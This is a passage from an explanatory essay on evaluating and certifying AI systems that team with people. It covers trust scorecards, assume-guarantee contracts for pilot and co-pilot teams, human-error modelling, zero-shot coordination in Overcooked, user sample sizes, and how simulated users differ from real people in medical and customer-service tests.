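| Consistency | Explains any change from earlier judgments | Gives the same results on similar data |
| Accuracy | Makes correct judgments | Is accurate under the conditions of the scenario |
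| Visualization | Uses helpful pictures | Explains its output, for instance with heat maps |

Researchers later tested a version of the checklist that rates each of nine criteria from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), for a total between 9 and 36. Blasch and colleagues suggest that reasonably good ratings could indicate that a system is certifiable, but they call the checklist notional and say it needs refinement.

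They also hope the scorecard can move certification from performance to effectiveness, and they give the last three criteria as examples of effectiveness. The examples don't quite work, because one of them is accuracy, a measure of performance. Customer relevance would have been a better example, since the developer has to know who the customer is and what that customer is trying to do.

### Airport officers and intelligence analysts

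Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, tested whether higher scorecard ratings are associated with more trust and better work. They built two versions of each of two AI systems, one designed to score high and the other to score low.

The first system, Facewise, compares the photo on an identity document with a live photo to determine whether they show the same person. Officers from three US airports first judged 80 pairs of photos themselves, seeing the software's answer after each one, and could then change their own. Half the pairs were easy and half were hard, and many of the hard ones came from a database of siblings. The low-scoring version gave only its answer. The high-scoring version also gave a confidence figure, warned about expired documents and included a page about its data and methods. The researchers excluded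 six officers who were slow and inaccurate, which left 146 for the analysis, 73 using each version.

The second system, READIT, summarises and groups news reports and other short documents. Twenty-three government intelligence analysts used it to look for a terrorist plot in a fictional city and wrote a 250-word report, which four researchers graded against the correct solution.

The p-value in this table is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two versions had the same effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant if p is below 0.05.

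| Measure | Officers, high-scoring design | Officers, low-scoring design | p | Analysts, high-scoring design | Analysts, low-scoring design | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard total | 26.5 | 21.0 | < 0.001 | 27.8 | 19.9 | 0.002 |
| Trust, general questionnaire | 4.62 | 4.18 | 0.023 | 5.11 | 4.42 | 0.119 |
| Trust, questionnaire on purpose, process and performance | 4.26 | 4.00 | 0.188 | 4.57 | 3.73 | 0.135 |
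| Accuracy (officers) or report grade (analysts) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.097 | 2.82 | 3.33 | 0.505 |

The high-scoring design got better ratings in both groups and raised one measure of trust among the officers. It did not significantly improve performance in either group, and the officers took longer to respond with it (13.3 seconds compared with 11.3).

The result for accuracy is inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the rounded figures, runs from about half a point worse to four and a half points better, so the design may have helped a little. The group of analysts was too small to show much either way. Their reports were slightly worse with the high-scoring design. Salehi and colleagues suggest this may be because some analysts misread a chart that was supposed to earn the design points for visualization. Larger bubbles in the chart stood for more normal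 topics, but those analysts may have thought they stood for more important ones.

The ratings call for some caution because participants saw each criterion as a question next to a description of what their version did or lacked. For example, users of the low-scoring Facewise read that it did not name its image sources just before they rated it on sourcing, so their low ratings on that criterion are unsurprising.

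Two of the scorecard's developers, Blasch and James Sung, co-authored the study and helped with its conception, design and interpretation. The researchers had also built both versions to fit the scorecard. Salehi and colleagues answer that the participants, not the researchers, assigned the ratings, and that checking whether a tool measures what it should is only a first step. The developers' involvement is a reason to want an independent replication of the favourable results, but less of a reason to doubt the disappointing ones, which the researchers had no incentive to report.

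### Trust without better decisions

Both versions of Facewise used the same face-matching algorithm, so they were equally accurate. But the officers rated the high-scoring version's accuracy at 2.82 and the other's at 2.42, a significant difference. Some officers may have been rating how much information the software gave about its accuracy. Even so, a certifier who relied on these ratings would wrongly conclude that the high-scoring version was more accurate.

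Higher trust can make decisions worse when the software is less accurate than its users. Facewise was right on about 60% of the hard pairs and more than 95% of the easy ones. Suppose that officers alone are right on 70% of the hard pairs and 90% of the easy ones, and that, like the doctor who couldn't tell good advice from bad, they follow the software equally often in disagreements whether it is right or wrong. (The figures for the officers are invented.)

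| How often officers follow the software in a disagreement | Accuracy on hard pairs | Accuracy on easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 68% | 91% | 79.5% |
| 50% of the time | 65% | 92.5% | 78.8% |

More trust helps on the easy pairs and does more damage on the hard ones. Officers would do better, reaching 80.3%, if they followed the software half the time on easy pairs and a fifth of the time on hard ones. Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine whether trust matched the system's reliability in this way. Their figures suggest that the officers gained little from working with the software. On 40 easy and 40 hard pairs, Facewise alone would be right about 78% of the time, and the officers using it reached 77% and 75%.

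The scorecard also doesn't separate the machine from its user when users do the rating. Among officers with the same version of Facewise, the total had a standard deviation of almost six points, slightly more than the gap between the two designs. If the scores are normally distributed, an officer with the low-scoring version would give it a higher total than an officer with the high-scoring version about one time in four. A certifier who asked only a few officers could easily rank the designs in the wrong order.

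An inspector could avoid this problem by scoring only features that anyone can verify, such as whether the software displays a confidence figure or names the sources of its training images. A certificate could list these features without mentioning a user, and they would help buyers compare products. But one criterion on the scorecard is whether the system indicates and explains its uncertainty, and software that reported 95% confidence in its mistakes might still do well on it. The inspector would also have to check the confidence figures against the correct answers.

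For relevance and visualization, the certificate would have to record who gave the ratings and what they were using the system for. It would also need a better basis for a pass mark than this study provides, since nobody has shown that a system with 27 points leads to better decisions than one with 21. If an airport chose the higher-scoring version of Facewise, its officers would trust the software more and spend two seconds longer on each pair, but there is no good evidence that they would catch more impostors.

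## Can a machine be proved safe for every user who meets stated conditions?

The ratings of Facewise came from airport officers and may not hold for anyone else. A mathematical proof can cover people nobody has tested, as long as they behave in a stated way. Such proofs use the assume-guarantee contracts that Rushby proposed for software components, which state what a component will do if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. A machine's surroundings include its user, so a contract can state what the machine will do for any pilot who responds within five seconds.

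### Twelve seconds to clear a hazard

Suppose that an autonomous co-pilot watches for hazards, such as another aircraft on a collision course, and alerts a human pilot, who has to start an avoiding manoeuvre. The hazard must clear within 12 seconds of appearing. The pilot, the co-pilot and the aircraft each have a contract. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
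|---|---|---|
| Co-pilot | Its sensors can detect the hazard | It alerts the pilot within 2 seconds |
| Pilot | The co-pilot has given an alert | The pilot starts the right manoeuvre within 5 seconds |
| Aircraft | The pilot has started the right manoeuvre, and the wind is within limits | The manoeuvre clears the hazard within 4 seconds |

The contract for the whole team assumes a detectable hazard and wind within limits, and it guarantees that the hazard clears within 12 seconds. Rockwell Collins' *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016), a set of slides from an avionics company, gives the general form of the proof. At each step, the team's assumptions and the guarantees obtained so far must imply the next part's assumption:

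1. The team's contract assumes a detectable hazard, so the co-pilot's assumption holds and the alert comes within 2 seconds.
2. The alert satisfies the pilot's assumption, so the right manoeuvre starts within another 5 seconds.
3. The manoeuvre and the limits on wind satisfy the aircraft's assumption, so the hazard clears within another 4 seconds.
4. The total is at most 2 + 5 + 4 = 11 seconds, which is less than 12.

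The proof holds for any pilot who meets the five-second condition, novice or expert. It is a user-independent claim in which the set $U$ contains everyone who starts the right manoeuvre in time. It also sets a minimum across situations, because it applies to every hazard that satisfies the assumptions. A finite number of test flights could not establish that the claim holds for all such pilots and hazards.

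The proof's usefulness depends on how many real users belong to $U$. If 5% of trained users and 30% of untrained users take longer than five seconds to respond, the proof does not cover them. Some of them will still avoid the hazard, since a pilot who responds in 5.5 seconds clears it in 11.5. The same person may also respond in three seconds on a quiet flight and in nine when several alarms sound, so a certifier can't simply sort pilots into fast and slow.

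### Proofs that assume too much

A contract is easier to satisfy when it assumes more. Nuzzo (2024), in a poster on contracts for systems with AI components, gives a formal definition that makes this clear. Let $M$ be the set of behaviours possible with the machine, $A$ the set that the assumption allows and $G$ the set that the guarantee allows. The machine satisfies the contract if

$$M \cap A \subseteq G,$$

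which means that the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. If $A$ is empty, every machine satisfies the contract, however bad it is. Nuzzo therefore calls a contract "compatible" only if $A$ is not empty. That excludes assumptions nothing could satisfy, but it allows assumptions that hardly any human could.

In the timing example, the manoeuvre takes 4 of the 12 seconds, which leaves 8 for the co-pilot and the pilot together. Each row of this table describes a different co-pilot with a valid proof:

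| Co-pilot alerts within | Pilot must respond within | Trained users who are slower | Untrained users who are slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 7 seconds | 2% | 15% |
| 2 seconds | 6 seconds | 3% | 22% |
| 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 5% | 30% |
| 7 seconds | 1 second | 99% | 99% |

A manufacturer could truthfully describe the last co-pilot as proved safe for every user who meets the stated conditions, even though almost no users meet them. A buyer therefore needs to compare the conditions as well as the guarantees.

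The table also shows that cutting the machine's alert time from three seconds to one halves the share of untrained users the proof doesn't cover. But an earlier alert may rest on less evidence and cause more false alarms, and pilots who hear many false alarms may respond more slowly. Changing the co-pilot would then change the percentages in the last two columns, and the certifier would have to measure them again.

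### NASA's autonomous co-pilot

NASA funded a more detailed attempt from 2021 to 2023. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes the framework and applies it to short passenger flights over a city. A human pilot flies a simulated AW609, an aircraft with tilting rotors, alongside an autonomous co-pilot.

The two roles come from Crew Resource Management, the teamwork training that airline crews receive. The co-pilot must tell the pilot what it detects and wait for an acknowledgement, and the pilot makes the final decision. In one scenario, tall buildings make the GPS position unreliable. The co-pilot notices that GPS disagrees with a laser scanner and a motion sensor, and the pilot accepts or rejects its warning. In the other, the pilot sees a damaged vehicle on the landing pad and aborts the landing, and the co-pilot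 proposes another landing site.

The researchers then modelled the team in AADL, a language for describing the parts of a system and their connections, with the pilot as one of the parts. They wrote contracts for the pilot and the co-pilot in AGREE, a tool for proving properties of a system from the contracts of its parts, as the *AGREE Users Guide* explains. The pilot's contract requires the pilot to answer "agree" or "disagree" one time step after each warning about a sensor. Bhattacharyya and colleagues put the pilot's "requirements" in quotation marks because nobody can really impose requirements on a human. These "requirements" describe expected behaviour, which tests with pilots in a simulator could check. The interface can also enforce some of them. For example, it could disable the button for aborting a landing whenever the aircraft isn't landing, so that there is no need to assume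 the pilot won't press it then.

From these contracts, AGREE proved nine properties of the team, including the following:

- If the pilot agrees that the current sensor is unreliable and the co-pilot has recommended another, the team switches to the recommended sensor.
- If the pilot disagrees, the sensor stays the same.
- An unreliable sensor stays in use only if the pilot disagreed with the warning, the sensor has only just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available one step earlier.

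These proofs assume that the co-pilot meets its own contract. To check that, the researchers translated the co-pilot's rules into the language of nuXmv, a program that searches a model's possible states for violations. They ran 24 checks for the sensor scenario and 26 for the aborted landing.

The whole process revealed nine errors. Five were in the design of the co-pilot, two in the translation, one in the co-pilot's requirements and one in the pilot's. In one case, the co-pilot recommended a replacement sensor without checking that it was reliable, although the co-pilot's contract required the check. In another, a wrongly declared variable caused nuXmv to report that properties held when they should have failed.

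The two halves of the argument also didn't match exactly, because the researchers had developed the co-pilot in parallel with the team model, and the actual co-pilot had no concept of a "recommended sensor". They therefore checked the closest equivalent of each requirement. CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a project description from the US Naval Postgraduate School, claims that no current method links the desired properties of a whole system to software requirements that engineers can verify, particularly for human-machine teams. That claim looks too strong, because the NASA-funded work came close to making this link, though only for one small team.

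### Pilots who answer wrongly or not at all

The contract in the case study requires the pilot to answer warnings but not to answer them correctly, so a pilot who rejects every correct warning still satisfies it. The team could continue to navigate by a faulty GPS without violating any of the properties listed above. The proof shows that the pilot's decisions take effect, but not that they are good. In terms of the doctor example, the contract doesn't restrict $c$ or $w$, which describe the pilot's reliance on the co-pilot.

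A stricter contract could require the pilot to accept correct warnings and reject incorrect ones, but the proof would then assume most of what a certifier wants to find out about the team.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues left late and missing answers to later work. Davis, in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, reports that the project went on to analyse delayed responses as faults. Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, give the result for a pilot who doesn't answer at all. Two team requirements fail. One is simply that the pilot answers. The other is the restriction on keeping an unreliable sensor, and the analysis produced a counterexample with two steps:

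1. The sensor in use becomes unreliable, and a reliable one is available. The pilot doesn't answer the warning.
2. The co-pilot has no permission to switch, so the team is still using the unreliable sensor, although the pilot never disagreed with the warning.

Their newer co-pilot can switch sensors by itself if the pilot doesn't answer within five seconds and the error is in the range they class as safety-critical. They tested this feature in simulation, but the counterexample concerns the team without this feature.

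A similar change would strengthen the timing example. If the co-pilot starts the manoeuvre itself after five seconds without an answer, the hazard clears within 11 seconds even if the pilot has fainted. The proof then no longer has to assume how fast the pilot responds. But the pilot's role has changed from carrying out the manoeuvre to vetoing it, and a false alert can now make the aircraft swerve needlessly. The certifier therefore needs less evidence about slow pilots and more about false alerts and pilots who wrongly use the veto.

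### Models of what users might do

A contract with a single condition, such as a five-second limit, is a very simple model of a person. *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2012) compares three more detailed ways to include human behaviour in a proof.

The simplest assumption about the user is that they might give any input the interface accepts. If no sequence of inputs can cause a failure, the machine is safe for every possible user, and the certifier doesn't need to know anything about them. This would be the ideal result for certification, but it often can't be achieved. A pilot can always crash an aircraft, so a proof that allows the pilot to do anything will fail. The method can also report dangerous sequences that no real person would perform.

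Cognitive models are more selective because they derive the user's actions from the user's goals, beliefs and knowledge. Analysts have used them to compare novices with experts and to predict errors such as forgetting the last step after achieving the main goal. For example, someone may take the money from a cash machine and leave the card. But these models miss any error whose cause the analyst left out.

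Task models describe the correct procedure as a hierarchy of activities and actions. *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model* (Bolton and Bass, 2010) keeps the task model separate from the models of the device, the interface and the environment, so an analyst could model a different user with the same device. A proof with an ordinary task model covers only users who follow the procedure. Bolton and colleagues therefore developed a method that automatically adds errors to the procedure, so that the simulated operator may skip an action, jump to another part of the task, repeat an action or do something that doesn't belong there. When they applied it to a radiation therapy machine, they found an operator error that could cause a problem and a design change that prevented it.

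The analyst sets a maximum number of errors because the number of cases grows quickly with each error allowed. In a procedure with ten steps, there are 10 ways to skip one step, 45 ways to skip two and 120 ways to skip three. Including the correct sequence, that makes 176 cases before the analyst adds repetitions or jumps. With a limit of three, a successful proof means that the machine is safe for any operator who makes at most three errors of the modelled kinds. This condition is more realistic than perfect behaviour, but someone still has to find out how often operators exceed the limit.

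None of these three kinds of model includes how often people make each error. Bolton, in *Using formal methods to engineer safe, secure, and resilient human-interactive systems*, lists the prediction of human error rates among his research topics, and Nuzzo cites work on stochastic contracts, which allow for uncertainty in what a component does. As a simple version for the timing example, suppose that the co-pilot's alert is on time in at least 99% of cases and a trained pilot's response in at least 95%. At least one of them is late in no more than 1% + 5% = 6% of cases, so the hazard clears in time in at least 94%, even if the two tend to be late together. With untrained pilots who are late in 30% of cases, the guarantee falls to 69%. Neither figure would be acceptable for preventing collisions, so it would be sensible to change the design.

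### Co-pilots that learn from their pilots

The co-pilot in the 2021 case study followed fixed rules, but Ganeriwala and colleagues describe a version that learns when its pilot wants a warning. It must never warn about errors in the normal range and must always warn about errors in the safety-critical range. In the two ranges between these, it learns from rewards, becoming more likely to warn if the pilot accepts its warnings and less likely if the pilot rejects them. Davis reports that the project proved each requirement again after adding a learning function.

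This is a good way to combine learning with proof, because the contract limits what the co-pilot can learn. But the co-pilot can still differ from one pilot to another. A pilot who dislikes interruptions will train it to stay quiet in the two middle ranges, and a colleague who takes over the aircraft may then not get warnings they would have wanted.

The evidence about learning is limited because the researchers used a scripted pilot with fixed preferences. In a NASA review, *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) report that the co-pilot's preferences settled after about 35 of 50 trials, but different starting values could lead to different final thresholds. They also warn that a learned component may no longer meet its specification if its users want alerts at different thresholds than the users it learned from did.

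Even the learning co-pilot consists of readable rules, with numbers that determine which rule it follows. A language model has no such rules to translate for a program like nuXmv, so a certifier would probably have to apply the contract to a simpler program around the model, such as one that sounds the alarm for every critical error, whatever the model recommends.

### Evidence for the five seconds

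The main objection to all these proofs is that assumptions about people are hard to validate. In their review *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu point out that an analysis based on an invalid model can miss real problems and report ones that don't exist. Researchers at Iowa State University, whose work Neogi and colleagues describe, concluded that nobody can trust the results of a formal safety analysis if its model omits dangerous scenarios.

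Some of the designers' assumptions may be false. In another project that Neogi and colleagues describe, researchers at Penn State simulated a day of drone deliveries, with 60 flights and one failing battery. They tried several ways of monitoring the drones, and none detected the problem perfectly. Accuracy depended on which member of the team had the information and when the check took place. A contract that assumes a supervisor always notices a failing battery would therefore be unrealistic, even if the proof built on it were flawless.

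Defenders of contracts can reply that every safety case depends on assumptions about people, and that a contract at least states them precisely enough to test. This is an advantage. In the timing example, a tester knows to measure the time between the alert and the start of the right manoeuvre, and that the team will miss its deadline if this takes more than six seconds. Without the contract, the tester might accept a pilot's average reaction time as sufficient evidence.

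But stating an assumption doesn't ensure that anyone tests it properly. Boeing also stated its assumption that 737 MAX pilots would respond immediately, but its simulator tests left out some of the alarms. Neogi and colleagues report that the industry still has no well-established document on how to validate such assumptions or what justification they need. After the two accidents, aviation authorities asked committees of SAE, a standards body, to address the problem, and a subcommittee has begun drafting reports.

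A contract can also omit some of what the user contributes to safety. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those cases the crew had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. These crews succeeded by doing something no designer had specified. A proof that represents the pilot only as someone who answers alerts omits this ability, and a designer who relied on the proof alone might remove the information or controls that make it possible.

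The proof therefore shifts much of the work from testing the whole team to collecting evidence about its users. An airline that bought the co-pilot could rely on the proof that 2 + 5 + 4 is less than 12, but it would have to show that its own pilots start the right manoeuvre within five seconds when they are tired, busy and hearing every alarm that a real hazard would set off. It would also need a way to judge this for newly hired pilots, since a licence doesn't state a response time.

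## Can tests with many partners, or with machines in place of people, cover users not yet met?

The people who take part in a test are rarely the people who will later use the agent. An airline, for example, can time the pilots it employs, but not the ones it will hire next year. A tester can try the agent with many varied partners and generalise from them, or let a program play the user, which is much cheaper.

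### Agents that have only worked with themselves

Researchers call cooperation with an unknown teammate "ad hoc teamwork". "Zero-shot coordination" means cooperating with partners the agent never trained with. Researchers in both fields try to explain why an agent that works very well with one partner may fail with another.

Self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself, is a common way to train game-playing programs and has produced some that beat human experts at Go and other competitive games. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, use two small games to show why this success doesn't carry over to cooperation, where a plan that relies on perfect play can fail if the partner makes a mistake. In the competitive game, the agent picks a move that earns it 3 points against a perfect opponent and 7 if the opponent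 blunders. In the cooperative game, it picks a move that earns both players 8 points if the partner plays perfectly but only 1 if the partner blunders.

Agents that train together can also develop private conventions. In the card game Hanabi, where players give each other hints, some agents learned to say "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was safe to play, which no human partner would immediately understand.

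Carroll and colleagues built a simple version of the video game Overcooked to measure the problem. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, pour it into a dish and serve it for 20 points. The researchers compared three kinds of agent in five kitchens. One had trained with copies of itself, another with a population of other agents, and the third with a program that imitated recorded human players.

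The first two agents did very well with agents like themselves but much worse with a second imitation of human play, built from separate recordings. Then 60 people each played with one of the three agents. The agent trained on human behaviour scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two.

The self-play agents failed in ordinary ways. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot. If a person filled the bottom one, the agent stood waiting for soup that nobody was making. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents acted as if everyone would walk round in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

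The differences between agents were smaller with people than with the program that imitated them, perhaps because people learned an agent's habits and worked around them. Testing with a rigid program may therefore underrate how well a bad agent would do with people. But the team's score does not show who adapted, and a tired or busy person may adapt less readily.

These were small neural networks, each trained for a single kitchen, so the scores don't show how well a current language model cooperates. But the reasons for the failures still apply when a developer tests an agent only with copies of itself.

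### Partners the agent has never met

The usual remedy is to train or test the agent with a partner population, a varied set of human or artificial users. The test partners must be different from the training partners, or the test will only show that the agent can work with partners it has already encountered.

In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), researchers recorded games between many artificial players and sorted the players' strategies into types. Their new agent, TALENTS, predicts what a partner of each type would do next, compares the predictions with what the partner does, and plays to suit the type that fits best. It can switch to a different type during a game if the partner changes strategy.

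They tested it with 12 artificial partners that it had not met in training. This table gives the average scores for a training population of 24 agents with varied preferences. GAMMA is an earlier method that also generates new training partners. The simple agent learned one way to play with the whole population.

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Simple agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
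| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

TALENTS was clearly best in two kitchens and did about as well as the simple agent in the ring. It lost in the last kitchen, where each cook has a separate share of the work. The researchers suspect that TALENTS spent too much of its training there with incompetent partners and so had little chance to learn the task.

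The researchers also recruited 119 people online, each of whom played one four-minute round with each of the three agents. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents, and people rated it above the simple agent for trust and how smoothly the team worked. Judging by the reported statistics, about 85 people remained in the score comparison after the researchers removed inactive players. TALENTS had never trained on human data, so the result is encouraging evidence that artificial partners can prepare an agent to work with people. The researchers had to slow the agents down, though, because the game allows ten actions a second and people manage three or four.

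TALENTS, as its developers acknowledge, can generalise only to partners who behave like those in its training data. They guarantee mathematically that, with a truly new kind of partner, it will do no worse than its response to the most similar strategy it knows. But that strategy may be nothing like the new partner's. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. An agent trained with a varied population ignored this and added onions, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners had different habits but had all wanted onion soup.

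### The average partner and the worst one

The 2025 study reports only averages over its test partners. That suits the third of the four claims about the navigation device, the average over a population, but a user-independent claim also needs the result for the worst partner. Suppose that agent A averages 640 points over 12 partners but scores only 50 with one of them, while agent B averages 600 and never scores below 450. If the standard is 400 points with every partner, only B meets it. (These figures are invented.)

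An agent's worst result tends to fall as the tester adds partners, so two agents must face the same partners for a fair comparison. The worst result may also reflect the partner more than the agent. In a cooking task, for example, no agent can do well with a partner who blocks the doorway.

Carroll and colleagues get round this by training an additional agent directly with the test partner, to estimate how well any agent could do with that partner. An agent that scores 50 with an awkward partner has done well if the best possible score is 60, but has failed if the best possible score is 500. This method works only for artificial partners, since a person can't sit through the thousands of practice games that the training needs. With people, a tester can compare the agent with a human teammate instead. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents,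 and only one of the agents did better than an expert human partner.

### Why 59 users, and why 1,000 sessions may not be enough

The arithmetic behind the 15-person tests of medical devices also works for larger samples. If the agent fails with 5% of users, the chance that 59 randomly drawn users all succeed is

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048.$$

A tester who sees 59 successes in a row can therefore say with 95% confidence that the agent fails with fewer than 5% of users like these. Here is the same calculation for other numbers:

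| Users tested, all successful | Share of failures ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% or more |
| 46 | 6.3% or more |
| 59 | 5% or more |
| 299 | 1% or more |
| 2,995 | 0.1% or more |

As with the eight nurses and their 240 heart scans, the number of users matters more than the number of sessions. Suppose the delivery firm tests its navigation device with ten couriers for 100 trips each. The firm will learn a lot about these ten couriers. But if 10% of the couriers it might hire don't understand the language of the directions, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten has this problem. In that case, another 1,000 trips with the same people won't reveal it. With 59 couriers, the chance of missing the problem is 0.2%.

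Counting decisions as if they were people can make a test seem to show more than it does. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin conditions with the help of a language model, giving 736 paired decisions. If all 46 had met some standard, the tester could rule out a failure rate of 6.3% or more among physicians. Treating each decision as a separate physician would wrongly lower that figure to 0.4%.

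The firm still needs several trips with each courier, because one late parcel doesn't show that a courier is late too often. Twenty trips are usually enough to tell a courier who is on time on 95% of trips from one who is on time on 59%. Testing 59 couriers on 20 trips each takes 1,180 trips, slightly more than before, but covers nearly six times as many couriers.

The rule often rejects good agents. An agent that fails with 1% of users has a 55% chance of getting through 59 users without a failure. A tester who allows one failure needs 93 users for the same confidence, and such an agent then passes 76% of the time. The tester has to choose the rule before the test, because adding users after a failure until the agent passes would invalidate the 95% confidence.

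The rule's weakest part is its assumption that users are randomly drawn. The physicians in the skin study were recruited by direct email, and those who accepted may be more interested in AI than those who didn't. The rule also doesn't cover new kinds of user. If the firm starts hiring in another country, the 59 couriers are no longer a random sample of its users. Even when the test goes well, the remaining 5% of users may all belong to one group, which is a reason to test known user groups separately as well.

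### Patients who leave things out

Finding 59 suitable people for every version of an agent is slow and expensive. A language model can play the user thousands of times a day instead, but its results are useful only if it makes the mistakes people make.

In February 2026, Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford and elsewhere published a medical trial in *Nature Medicine*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain doctor-written descriptions of medical situations and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use, such as an internet search. The figures here come from a Reuters report published by Newsmax, *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026).

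| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people who used language models did no better than the control group. A claim about the models alone, that they identify the condition 95% of the time, would have been true on these cases but nearly useless to the patients.

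Accuracy was lost both in what people told the model and in what it told them. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that participants often didn't know what information the model needed, and that its replies mixed good and bad recommendations. For example, two people described symptoms of the same condition, bleeding on the brain. The model told the one who wrote of the "worst headache ever" to go to hospital, but told the other, who called the headache "terrible", to lie down in a dark room.

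Simulated patients remove much of this difficulty. According to *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express, people in the trial often left out relevant information, unlike the simulated patients that developers often use to test such systems. A simulated patient with the whole scenario in its instructions can easily recite it, without having to decide which symptoms are worth mentioning.

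The trial's participants described invented illnesses, and people may explain their own symptoms differently. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* adds that the models have since been replaced, and that OpenAI says its newer ones are significantly better at health questions. That is plausible, but better medical knowledge can't raise the first figure in the table much, since it was already 94.9%, so the newer models would have to be better at asking for details the patient left out.

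Later studies have tested newer systems without putting people in the conversation. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 written cases to test whether a health chatbot recognised how urgent they were, and found that it underestimated 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected that the test forced the model to choose a letter from A to D and stopped it from asking questions. They tested five newer models on 17 scenarios, using both that exam format and messages written like a patient's. Their objection is fair, because an exam question is an odd substitute for a user. But a patient-style message written by a researcher is also a substitute, so neither study repeats the Oxford trial. The Oxford team plans similar trials in other countries and languages.

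### Simulated customers and real ones

Tests of AI agents now routinely use simulated users. In tau-bench, a widely used benchmark for customer service, a language model plays a customer with private instructions, such as to change a flight. The agent has to talk to the customer, follow the company's rules and update a database. A program then checks whether the database is correct.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. With most general-purpose models in the customer's place it did better, reaching as much as 77.8%. The simulated customers were easier to serve because they volunteered more information, were more polite and complained less. Here is how GPT-4o compared with people as a customer:

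| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Were short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Were polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changed strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues also combined behaviour, task results and ratings into an index of how closely a simulator resembles people. The best of 31 simulators scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Better models were not reliably better simulators. The agent did worse with the four models trained specially for this kind of role than it did with people, apparently because those models had trouble following the instructions. In a small experiment, telling a simulator how simulators were known to differ from people made some of its behaviour more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

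The people also disagreed with the program that checked the database. They judged 70.6% of the attempts it marked as failures to be successes, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. The database check is therefore an artificial part of such a test, as the simulated user is.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a certifier could not correct simulated results by subtracting a fixed amount, say 14 points, from each one. The study tested an older agent, GPT-4o, on 18 retail tasks that covered six levels of difficulty. The simulation predicted no success on the hardest tasks, but the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with people in the United States. On tasks where the simulation predicted 60% success, the agent succeeded in 39.0% of attempts.

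Chance may account for part of the first gap. The researchers appear to have taken the simulated rates from the same five runs they used to sort the tasks, and an agent that succeeds at a task one time in five will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Chance is a poor explanation for the second gap. With the same simulator, the agent succeeded on about 68% of all retail tasks, so it should have done slightly better when it repeated the 60% tasks, not much worse. However, there were only three tasks at each level.

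A single simulated customer also gives one success rate for everybody, so it can't show which users the agent serves badly. Among the participants in the United States, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 members. The dialect difference remained significant after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between countries were small and not significant. For a user-independent claim, the 11-point gap between the dialect groups matters more than an error in the overall average.

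### Testing the simulated user

Simulators differ from each other as well as from people. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested one agent, GPT-5.5, on 375 tasks with seven different models playing the customer. The agent's average success ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. Without GPT-5.4-mini, the customer model that produced the lowest figure, the range is 72.0% to 79.6%, which is still wide enough to decide whether an agent passes.

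They also checked whether the simulated customers had followed their own instructions. In 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded, the customer had broken at least one instruction. Most often, the customer gave information before the agent asked for it, such as a name and telephone number at the start. This hardly changed how often the agent succeeded, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call on average, so it could pass a test of gathering information without gathering all of it.

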